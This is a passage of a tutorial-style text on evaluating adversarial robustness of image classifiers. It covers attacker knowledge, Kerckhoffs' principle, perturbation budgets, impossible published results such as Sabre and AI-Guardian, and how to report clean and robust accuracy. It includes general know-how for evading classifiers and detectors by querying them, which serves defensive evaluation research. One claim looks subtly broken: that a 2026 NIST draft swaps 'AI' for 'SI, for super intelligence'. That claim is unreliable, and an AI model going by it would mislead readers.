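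The number of attempts an attacker is allowed belongs in the threat model because it can greatly change the measured robustness. In his attack on the face recognition detector AmI, Carlini retried until an image got through, which took a median of 25 attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%. An evaluation would then find that AmI stops about 97% of attacks with one attempt allowed per face, about 92% if the attacker is locked out after three refusals, and none with unlimited attempts. These figures are rough because the chance surely varies from face to face.

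Refusals also create problems for the defender. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. An attacker who wanted to overload the analysts would count every refusal as a success. Defenses also refuse some harmless inputs, which is why the guidelines ask for clean accuracy at different rejection thresholds.

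### What the attacker may know

Authors usually summarize the attacker's knowledge in a single term. A black-box attacker, unlike a white-box attacker, knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see outputs. "Gray-box" covers everything between these two extremes. The table separates the kinds of knowledge that these terms combine.

| Knowledge | An attacker who has it | An attacker who lacks it |
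|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Computes gradients on the real model | Trains a substitute model, attacks that, and submits the results to the real one |
| Training data | Can train a very similar substitute | Has to collect similar data |
| Training algorithm and defense | Designs an adaptive attack | Has to guess what could defeat the defense |
| Random choices during classification | Attacks the exact random values in use | Looks for an input that works for most values |
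| Query access | Tries out inputs on the real system | Relies on attacks transferring from a substitute |
| Scores for each class | Estimates gradients from how the scores change | Searches along the border between two labels, usually with more queries |

The number of permitted queries matters too. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A claim of black-box robustness against an attacker limited to 100 queries is therefore much weaker than a claim of robustness against an attacker allowed 100,000.

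The terms "white-box" and "gray-box" also have conflicting definitions. Suppose an attacker knows a network's architecture and every weight but has never seen the training data. Carlini and colleagues define white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, which this attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in their definition of white-box knowledge and give this attacker as an example of gray-box knowledge. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, defines a gray-box attacker as one with limited knowledge of the model and gives the training data as an example of what the attacker might know. An author can avoid this confusion by listing what the attacker has in one sentence.

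More knowledge can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. A model that resists every white-box attack at a given budget therefore also resists every black-box attack at that budget, but the reverse does not hold. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues discuss only white-box evaluation in detail.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and legitimate secrets

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which the users can change. Cryptographers have generalized this into Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system must stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable secret is known. Security engineers call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity".

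Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They want authors to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and they consider it unreasonable to rely on keeping the algorithm secret, even in a black-box threat model. For example, a black-box attacker on PixelDefend would know that a generative model cleans each image before classification but would not have the weights of that model or the classifier.

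A defender may still keep a limited amount of information secret if they justify doing so. Carlini and colleagues give two tests that a legitimate secret should generally pass, as the key of a good cipher does. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about the secret by querying the system.

They illustrate the tests with two uses of randomness. In one, the defense makes new random choices every time it classifies an input, for example by adding newly drawn noise to the image on each query. The attacker knows how the defense generates the noise but not which values it will draw next. This secret passes the tests because the defense replaces the values automatically and earlier outputs contain no information about the next draw.

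In the other, the defense adds one fixed random vector to the network's output on every query. Suppose the network alone gives an image scores of 2.0 for "dog", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "cat", and the defended system returns 1.7, 1.2 and 0.6. An attacker who has the network can run it without the vector and subtract its scores from the defended system's. The differences, -0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, are the secret vector. The defender could easily choose a new vector, but the attacker could find that one with a single query too. Returning only labels would slow the attacker down but not solve the problem. The vector shifts the point at which the system switches from one label to another, so an attacker could work out the vector's effect from a series of images near that point.

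A network's weights are hard to keep secret and hard to replace after a leak, although many black-box threat models treat them as secret. Retraining a large model is expensive, and it may not help much, because adversarial examples for one model often fool another with a different architecture and training data. Even without a leak, attackers can use queries to extract information about a model or to train a substitute.

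A secret can pass both tests and still provide little protection. An attacker who knows the distribution of the noise can search for a change that works on average over many draws. According to the guidelines, authors who evaluate randomized defenses should do the same and state what the attacker knows about the randomness. Retries also help the attacker. If an altered image fools the model on 30% of draws, the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 97%.

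### The attacker who is unaware of the defense

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples against attackers with three levels of knowledge. They credited this scheme to work by Battista Biggio and colleagues. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and crafts adversarial examples for the undefended classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector.

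The zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know a detector is in place, made sense in a paper meant to break defenses. If a detector misses this attacker's examples, it will not stop anyone better informed, and the researcher can skip the harder attack. Catching those examples, however, is almost no evidence that the detector would stop a better-informed attacker.

In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and Wagner asked others to stop citing their paper in support of this threat model, but the request had limited effect. The 2021 review of detectors lists the zero-knowledge attacker as a standard category and defines it without any warning. The 2022 paper on diverse decision boundaries adopts the zero-knowledge attacker "in line with" the work of Carlini and Biggio. It also tests against a perfect-knowledge attacker, so its claims do not depend on the weak assumption alone. But it describes the zero-knowledge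 attacker as "black-box", which makes ignorance of the defense sound like the ordinary lack of access to a model's weights. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, even a black-box attacker should be assumed to know about the defense.

Carlini used an unaware attacker again in the 2019 evaluation of AmI, and this time explained the choice in a footnote. He wanted to show that AmI fails "even under this incredibly weak threat model", and he did not want to use Caffe, the software framework AmI was written in. He warned in the footnote that future defenses should not argue for their security under this threat model alone. He also expected an attack designed specifically for AmI to succeed just as often and be much more efficient than his 25 attempts.

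### The objection that operators keep secrets

Companies that run spam filters and fraud detectors do not publish their weights, and many do not describe their defenses either. Someone who protects such a system could object that a white-box evaluation measures the wrong attacker, and there is evidence for this view. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and call black-box attacks the most practical kind. Researchers who examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors say one man later used wigs to get fake driver's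 licenses past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

These cases show that real attackers often use simple methods, but they are not evidence that secrecy protects a system. The man with the wigs succeeded without knowing anything about the network. The phishing sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any attack that produced a confident wrong answer.

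Attackers can also learn secret details of a system through normal use. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that responses such as "request denied" let an attacker learn which inputs a system accepts. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the classifier's state. Anyone who can obtain a copy of a widely distributed detector can test inputs on it until one passes. Barreno and colleagues listed information hiding among possible defenses, and thought that hiding the features a system relies on may be realistic when it has few deployments. But they doubted that keeping the training data secret helps much, because an attacker usually knows something about the problem already. Researchers have since evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training their own model to imitate it and using what they learned to attack the original.

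The objection is strongest when estimating how much damage to expect this year. White-box accuracy does not predict how often today's criminals will succeed, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a paper about one particular spam detector, whose attackers cannot access the model, needs a different evaluation. The objection is weaker as a reason to leave out the white-box result. An operator can report accuracy both with the secret intact and after a leak, and the difference shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

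### From intrusion detection to the NIST taxonomy

The scheme of goals, knowledge and capabilities is older than most research on adversarial images. Barreno and colleagues, using network intrusion detection as their running example, classified attacks by influence (whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes the finished system), specificity (from a single input to any input), and the kind of security violation (integrity or availability). They discussed the attacker's knowledge separately and assumed, as "a standard security practice", that the learning algorithm is common knowledge. In *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), the group used its taxonomy to guide attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes and asked how to determine whether a learning system is secure enough.

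Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, the three parts called for in the 2019 guidelines. They expressed the goal as a function that the attacker tries to maximize. Knowledge could include the type of learning algorithm, the form of its decision function and the labels it returns for inputs the attacker chooses. Their attacker could alter test data but not training data.

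*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, puts the same scheme into symbols. The attacker's knowledge is θ, which for perfect knowledge equals (D, X, f): the training data, the features and the classification function. The attacker starts with a set of samples A and may turn it into any set A′ in Ω(A), the space of possible modifications. A function W(A′, θ) measures how well the modified samples meet the attacker's goal. The best attack is then

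A* = the A′ in Ω(A) that maximizes W(A′, θ)

For an untargeted white-box attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Ω(A) contains the permitted versions of each image, W can be the network's loss, and θ includes the network f. Changing W to reward one chosen label makes the attack targeted. Removing f from θ forces the attacker to use a substitute model. If an author leaves any of the three unstated, the maximization and the model's robustness are not well defined.

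NIST's taxonomy, whose latest final edition dates from March 2025, keeps this structure and extends it beyond adversarial examples. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, it divides attackers' objectives into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. For generative systems it adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. It describes an attacker's capabilities against predictive systems by whether they can control the training data, test data, model or source code, whether they can query the model, and whether they can set the labels of training samples. It classifies the attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box.

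In these terms, the white-box attacker on CIFAR-10 commits an integrity violation through control of test data. This description is too coarse for a testable claim because it covers both targeted and untargeted attacks and sets no limit on the attacker's changes to the data. NIST distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks only later, when it describes evasion methods. The taxonomy is meant to give standards and practice guides a common language, so authors still have to add the details.

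On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), for comment until 18 December. It still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions such as browsing the web or running code, and has a separate index for them. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI".

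## Stating the perturbation set and the attacker's budget

The third part of a threat model, after the attacker's goals and knowledge, is what the attacker can do. For image classifiers, authors usually describe this with a perturbation set. If they define the set exactly, readers can sometimes tell, without running any code, that a reported accuracy is impossible.

### Distances between images

Most authors define the set by a distance D and a budget ε. A CIFAR-10 image x has 3,072 color values between 0 and 1, and its perturbation set is

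S(x) = every x′ in [0, 1]^3,072 with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The values of x′ have to stay between 0 and 1 because an ordinary image file can't store anything else. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attacks that follow this definition, with a limit of eight brightness levels per value. A check of all 120,000 attacked images, after they were saved as 8-bit files, found every one inside the set. About 6% were identical to the original, mostly because rounding erased very small changes.

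The evaluator needs a limit on distance to know the correct label for an altered image. Carlini and colleagues explain that this kind of threat model assumes small changes do not alter the true class. The original photo's label is then correct for every image in the set, so nobody has to relabel the altered images.

The usual distances belong to one family, called Lp. Suppose an attacker changes one color value by 0.3, another by 0.4, and leaves the rest alone:

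- L0 counts the changed values, so the distance is 2.
- L1 adds up the changes, which gives 0.7.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.4.

An L0 budget needs a unit, because some authors count pixels instead of individual color values. A pixel has three color values, so a budget of ten pixels lets the attacker change up to 30 values.

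Researchers regularly default to L1, L2 or L-infinity without further investigation, according to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The choice of distance should depend on the data. For features that are either 0 or 1, Carlini and colleagues suggest that L0 may be more suitable than L-infinity. An L-infinity budget below 1 allows no change to such features, and a budget of 1 allows every change.

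### Two measures of robustness

Carlini and colleagues give two common ways to turn a distance into a measure of robustness. One is the expected worst-case loss within a budget:

average over all (x, y) of [ the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ in S(x) ]

Here y is the correct label, f is the model, and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the result is the share of images on which the attacker can succeed. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the model's robust accuracy against an attacker with one particular budget.

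The other is the average smallest successful distance:

average over all (x, y) of [ the smallest D(x, x′) for any x′ with f(x′) ≠ y ]

It needs no budget and measures how much an attacker has to change a typical image. An image the model already misclassifies has a distance of 0. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the attacker's target label.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose that fooling model A on four test images takes changes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.17, while fooling model B takes 0.04 on each of them. The average distance is 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B, so A looks more robust. But an attacker with the usual budget of 0.031 fools A on three images and B on none. One image accounts for most of A's average. The median distance, which Carlini and colleagues also accept, is 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B.

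As with accuracy under attack, a weak attack makes both measures look better than they are.

### Comparing budgets across distances

On CIFAR-10, the most common L-infinity budget is still 8/255, or about 0.031, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). The standard L2 budget is 0.5. The two norms measure distance differently, so the larger number does not mean the L2 attacker is stronger.

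An L-infinity attacker can move all 3,072 values by 8/255. This gives an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker could move at most 254 values that far and stay within the L2 budget. But an L2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit, so neither perturbation set contains the other.

A model's accuracy under one of these budgets is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy under the other, and Carlini and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare defenses built for different distances. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 30 defended models under several distances. The table gives the robust accuracy of two of the CIFAR-10 models at the standard budgets, as estimated by the paper's strongest set of attacks.

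| Budget | Model trained against L-infinity attacks | Model trained against L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 67% | 36% |
| L2, 0.5 | 63% | 62% |
| L1, 12 | 8% | 52% |

An author could make either model look better by choosing the distance. If the L-infinity model's developers reported 67% and the L1 model's developers reported 52%, a reader who overlooked the budgets would pick the wrong model for an attacker who makes large changes to a few values.

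Some researchers try to match budgets in different norms by converting one into the other. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which attacks neural networks used as models of the brain, uses images with 150,528 values and an L-infinity budget of 3/255. The largest L2 change this allows is about 4.6, which the paper rounds up to its L2 budget of 5. The L2 attacker is strictly stronger because the L2 set contains the entire L-infinity set and many other images.

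### The scale of the color values

Readers can't interpret a budget without knowing the scale of the values it applies to. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists widely used image models that convert the same brightness levels, from 0 to 255, to different ranges. Some models also take standardized inputs, computed by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The table shows what an L-infinity budget of 0.031 allows on four scales.

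| Scale | Largest change to a color value |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 brightness levels |
| -1 to 1 | 4 levels |
| Standardized, with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 2 levels |
| 0 to 255 | None, because the smallest step is 1 |

An author who runs an attack with a budget of 0.031 on standardized inputs could unknowingly limit the attacker to a quarter of the usual perturbation size. The measured accuracy would be too high, and readers would see no sign of the error in the paper.

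Authors can easily prevent this. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines its budgets on the 0-to-1 scale and converts them whenever a model takes standardized inputs. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives each L-infinity budget as both a fraction and a decimal, such as 8/255 and 0.031373, and lists the L2 budgets separately. The fraction is clearest because its numerator is the number of brightness levels by which a pixel value may change.

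For L1 and L2, authors also have to say whether the budget is a total or an average. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) divides the L1 distance by the number of color values, which makes the budget independent of image size. Scionis and colleagues use the standard L1 budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet, whose images are much larger. The CIFAR-10 budget allows an average change of one brightness level per color value, while the ImageNet budget allows less than a tenth of a level for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

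### Impossible results

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray picture. This picture has the value 0.5 everywhere, and no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from that, so it belongs to every image's perturbation set. The model has to give it one label, which is correct for only one class of original images. With ten classes of equal size, robust accuracy can therefore be at most 10%, whatever the defense.

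The argument assumes that the model must answer. A detector could reject the gray picture, and an author who counts rejections as failed attacks could report more than 10%.

A similar argument works at smaller budgets. If two test images with different labels are no more than twice the budget apart, the image halfway between them is in both perturbation sets, and the model must be wrong about at least one of them. Carlini and colleagues also note that in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can raise the median size of the smallest successful perturbation to 9.

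Two papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, reported results that such arguments rule out. In a May 2024 post, Carlini describes a figure in the 2024 paper on Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of images before classification. The figure shows Sabre with over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. Carlini puts the highest possible accuracy at 10%. The exact limit is 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a 1, but Sabre's reported accuracy is still far above it.

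*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives an even higher figure of about 93%, which GPT-4 estimated from an image of the graph. In a reply included in the paper, Sabre's developers accept that the limit is "theoretically sound" but say that this "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations".

That reply would be reasonable if the adversarial example were hard to find, but the attacker only has to submit a gray picture, which takes no search. The reply amounts to an admission that the published number measures accuracy against the attacks the developers ran, and those attacks were too weak. Carlini later reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% at the much smaller budget of 0.3, after correcting a bug in the evaluation code.

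The other paper, from S&P 2023, presents AI-Guardian, a defense that alters each image in a secret way before classifying it. According to Carlini's post, the paper reported an attack success rate of only about 30% at a budget of 2.5, on a scale where the largest possible change is 1. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) gives the budget as 2.0. Both numbers are impossible, because an attacker with a budget of 1 can already replace any image with any other. The AI-Guardian paper also claimed that attackers who could overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time, even though that area usually contains nearly the whole digit.

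Carlini worked out AI-Guardian's secret by querying it, then attacked the developers' own models at a budget of 0.25, a value their paper had considered. The attack produced the label he wanted 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. The developers acknowledged that the attack works.

### Accuracy at every budget

One item on the 2019 checklist is to plot attack success against budget, which gives the same information as plotting accuracy against budget. The accuracy curve starts at clean accuracy when the budget is 0. At any other budget, its height is the share of images whose smallest distance for a successful attack is larger than that budget.

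This curve gives both measures of robustness. Its height at a given budget is the robust accuracy, and the area under it is the average smallest successful distance. In the example with four images, model A's curve stays at 100% up to 0.01 and at 25% from there to 0.17, so the area is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.05. Model B's curve stays at 100% up to 0.04 and then drops to 0%. The measures disagree because the curves cross at 0.04.

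The amount of computation needed to produce the curve depends on the attack. Some attacks search for the smallest successful change to each image, so a single run gives the whole curve. Others use a fixed budget. The evaluator can repeat these at many budgets or search for each image's smallest successful budget by repeatedly halving the range, as *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) does. For example, if an attack succeeds at 8/255 and fails at 4/255, the next attempt is at 6/255.

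The curve also helps expose bad attacks. Accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger set contains every image in the smaller one. The AI-Guardian paper reported an attack on MNIST that broke this rule, succeeding 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. The checklist also requires the curve to reach 0% eventually. If it doesn't, the attack is not working properly, because an attacker with no limit can always submit an image of another class.

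Authors were slow to report results at more than one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them had results for only one. Results at a single budget can hide large changes in how models rank. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. At the standard budget of 0.5, one model had 70% accuracy and another 59%. At larger budgets the second model was more accurate, and the area under its curve of accuracy against budget was slightly larger.

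The standard budget is a better guide under L-infinity, where Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that swapped ranks at larger budgets. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve, compared with the best result that any model in their collection achieves on each image. This ranking avoids choosing a budget but gives equal weight to ranges of budgets that may not matter. According to Carlini and colleagues, L-infinity noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. A testable claim still requires a chosen budget, and the curve lets readers check whether another choice would have changed the conclusion.

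### What a threat model may limit

A threat model may limit how much the attacker changes and how often they query the system, but not which method they use to find an adversarial example. Worst-case loss is the largest loss over the whole perturbation set, so it doesn't depend on the attack algorithm. If the model misclassifies a permitted image, that counts against the robustness claim whether the attacker found the image by using gradients, by guessing or by taking it from someone else's paper.

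Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. White-box attackers run the search on their own computers, where the defender can't stop them after step 100. The operator of an online service, however, can enforce a limit on queries by counting a user's requests and blocking the account.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but in some cases researchers have needed a million. They therefore suggest checking whether doubling the number of steps improves the attack, which would mean the original number was too small.

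Sabre's developers restricted the attacker's method. They told Carlini that their threat model covered only white-box attacks based on gradients, and they gave the same reason for not testing random noise. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and look only at the loss. The developers had therefore excluded attacks that the attacker in their threat model could easily carry out, and those attacks might have revealed that the gradients were misleading.

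A limit on the attacker's computing power can be legitimate if it reflects what attackers can afford, like the one that Tamirisa and colleagues based on the cost of training a model. But if an attack takes little computation, making it take ten times as much won't stop an attacker.

### The dispute over small distances

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that small-distance sets match few real attacks. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by a small Lp distance. They then looked for real situations with such an attacker. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit, and the table gives the paper's examples.

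| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that nobody can tell from the original | No convincing case found |
| Any version that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
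| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Some attackers don't need to keep their changes to an image subtle. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind that the picture is cropped, and spammers can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it. This is easier and more reliable than making subtle changes to the sign that fool a self-driving car, which is the field's favorite example.

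Gilmer and colleagues also object that Lp distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes color values by the full range wherever black meets white. A larger budget doesn't solve the problem because it also allows images that look completely different from the original.

They demonstrated the gap on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken at its stated L-infinity budget of 0.3. Changing only background pixels, away from the digit's strokes, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Adding a line at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model. The digits remained readable. The background changes were so large in every Lp distance that a budget that included them would also let the attacker substitute a different digit.

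Seven months later, Carlini and colleagues cited this paper in their guidelines (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both) and agreed that small-distance threat models do not match real threats perfectly. They defended such models as a well-defined minimum because researchers can state them exactly and, in principle, compute the result, which helps them work toward stronger defenses. *RobustBench* (2020), which presents a public ranking of defended models, similarly calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

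Lp robustness has a limited advantage in being well defined. Gilmer and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is so hard that researchers kept publishing numbers that others soon disproved. They also say that the best solutions train for the chosen distance and do not seem to carry over to other attacks. The results of Scionis and colleagues support this, since the model with 67% accuracy under L-infinity kept only 8% under L1.

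Whether robustness to small changes is necessary depends on the purpose of the work. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to cope with the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time. A determined attacker could still have beaten it, but it addressed a real problem. The threat model for a security product should therefore start from what its attackers do. Testing small changes is easier to justify in basic research, where a precise and repeatable test is valuable even if no criminal would use the attack.

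### Other perturbation sets

A perturbation set can be precise without a small distance bound. For example, an author could let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. Restricting these to whole degrees and pixels gives 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions. The evaluator can test every one and get the exact robust accuracy for this set, without relying on a clever search. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defense that claims to improve robustness in general against random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions, and noise.

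Recent work also combines limits. *Don't Waste the Noise* restricts both the average change over the whole image and the change at each location, with local limits that vary around 12/255. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a cap on each value to an L1 budget, which keeps the attacker from concentrating the whole budget in a few glaring dots. For one attack on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 reduced two software measures of visible difference by 68% and 62%. The paper notes that this does not prove people would fail to notice the changes.

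*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) addresses the problem that two changes of equal L-infinity size can affect an image's meaning differently. One may leave a photo of a rose hip recognizable while the other turns it into something else. If the budget is large enough to include both changes, a model can only reach perfect robust accuracy by giving a wrong answer for the second image. A budget small enough to exclude that change also excludes the harmless one, which the model ought to handle. The paper proposes a measure called PD threat that distinguishes between such changes even when their Lp size is the same.

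Another approach is to measure how similar two images look with a neural network. But these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples too, as the same paper points out, so an attacker could find an obvious change that the network scores as small. Text has no natural distance, since changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

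## Reporting clean accuracy with robust accuracy

Once a threat model fixes the perturbation set, an evaluator can measure accuracy under attack. The 2019 guidelines call for reporting clean accuracy as well, because a developer can easily raise one by letting the other fall.

### Why one number is not enough

A classifier that answers "dog" for every CIFAR-10 image never changes its answer under attack, whatever the budget. A paper that reports only how often attacks change the label can therefore report a perfect 0% for this classifier. Its clean accuracy of 10% shows that it is useless.

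Robust accuracy is harder to abuse because it counts only correct labels, so the same classifier also scores 10% on this measure. But a model with 55% robust accuracy can have any clean accuracy from 55% to 100%, and that difference matters a great deal to an operator whose inputs are mostly harmless. Clean accuracy alone is also inadequate, since an ordinary network's accuracy can drop from 95% on clean inputs to 0% under attack.

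Some researchers prefer the attack success rate. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses it because robust accuracy also depends on how accurate a model was before the attack. If the rate covers only images that the model first labeled correctly, then

attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

Suppose model A has 60% clean and 48% robust accuracy, and model B has 95% and 57%. B labels more images correctly both with and without an attack, but A looks twice as good by attack success rate, which is 20% for A and 40% for B. Readers who have both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate can calculate the robust accuracy.

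### When a defense is worth its cost

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defense that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be of little use in many situations. How much loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. As an illustration, suppose an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, while a defended one has 85% and 55%. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the share of inputs that a model labels correctly is

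(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 84.7% |
| 15.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 76% |
| 100% | 0% | 55% |

The defense lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on clean inputs and raises it by 55 on attacked ones. The undefended model makes fewer mistakes if attacks make up less than 10 / (10 + 55), or about 15%, of inputs. If 1% of inputs are attacked, the defense would cause a net 935 additional errors per 10,000 inputs.

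The formula comes from *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* by Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021). They object that most papers assume either that every input is an attack or that none is. They applied the formula to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, and found a break-even share of about 17%. They think an attacker could realistically control as little as 1% of inputs.

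These calculations assume that all errors cost the same, which Samsinger and colleagues state explicitly. An error on an attacked input is often worse, because the attacker chose it. If it costs k times as much as an error on a clean input, the break-even share in the example becomes 10 / (10 + 55k):

| Cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to a clean one | Break-even share of attacks |
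|---|---|
| One tenth | 65% |
| Equal | 15% |
| 10 times | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 0.18% |

If 1% of inputs are attacks, the defense is worth using when a successful attack does more than 18 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That is probably true for a face recognition lock but not for an app that sorts holiday photos. Researchers who propose a defense can't know how much harm each kind of error will do, but an operator who does can work out whether to use it if the paper reports clean and robust accuracy for both models.

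The result also depends on how strong an attack the evaluation uses. If a better attack later reduces the defended model's accuracy from 55% to 20%, the break-even share at equal costs rises from 15% to 33%. Conversely, real attackers may do less damage than the worst case. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) tested an adversarially trained model against opponents who pursue their own interests instead of trying to cause any error they can, and found that they generally did less harm than worst-case attackers. Without an attack, however, the model's accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for a model trained on clean data.

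A defense might also discourage attacks, an effect the simple formula leaves out. Samsinger and colleagues model an attacker who attacks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an attack costs half of what a success earns. Attacking the undefended model is profitable because every attempt works, but only 45% of attempts work on the defended one, so a rational attacker who knows about the defense does not attack. The defended model then keeps its 85% accuracy on all inputs, and the break-even share falls to about 10.5%. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such deterrence is common at present, because failed attacks cost attackers very little.

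### Defenses that reject inputs

A detector typically scores each input by how suspicious it looks and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of adversarial examples rejected (the true positive rate) against the share of harmless inputs rejected (the false positive rate). A detector that rejects everything has a true positive rate of 100%, so a high detection rate is uninformative without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

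Carlini and colleagues, who recommend this curve, add that some systems may refuse very noisy inputs, while others must classify inputs with ordinary noise correctly even if they may refuse adversarial examples. For the second kind of system, noisy images belong among the curve's harmless inputs.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports results at fixed detector thresholds. Its undefended CIFAR-10 classifier has 92.49% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under projected gradient descent. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, clean accuracy drops to 88.70% and accuracy under the same attack rises to 99.27%. On 10,000 clean test images, the detector would reject 500, including 379 that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

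Accuracy is higher under attack here because the paper counts rejections as successes on attacked images and as errors on clean ones. The classifier alone gets none of the attacked images right, so the 99.27% must consist of rejections. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) uses the same rule for rejections, because counting a rejected clean input as an error rules out defenses that reject everything.

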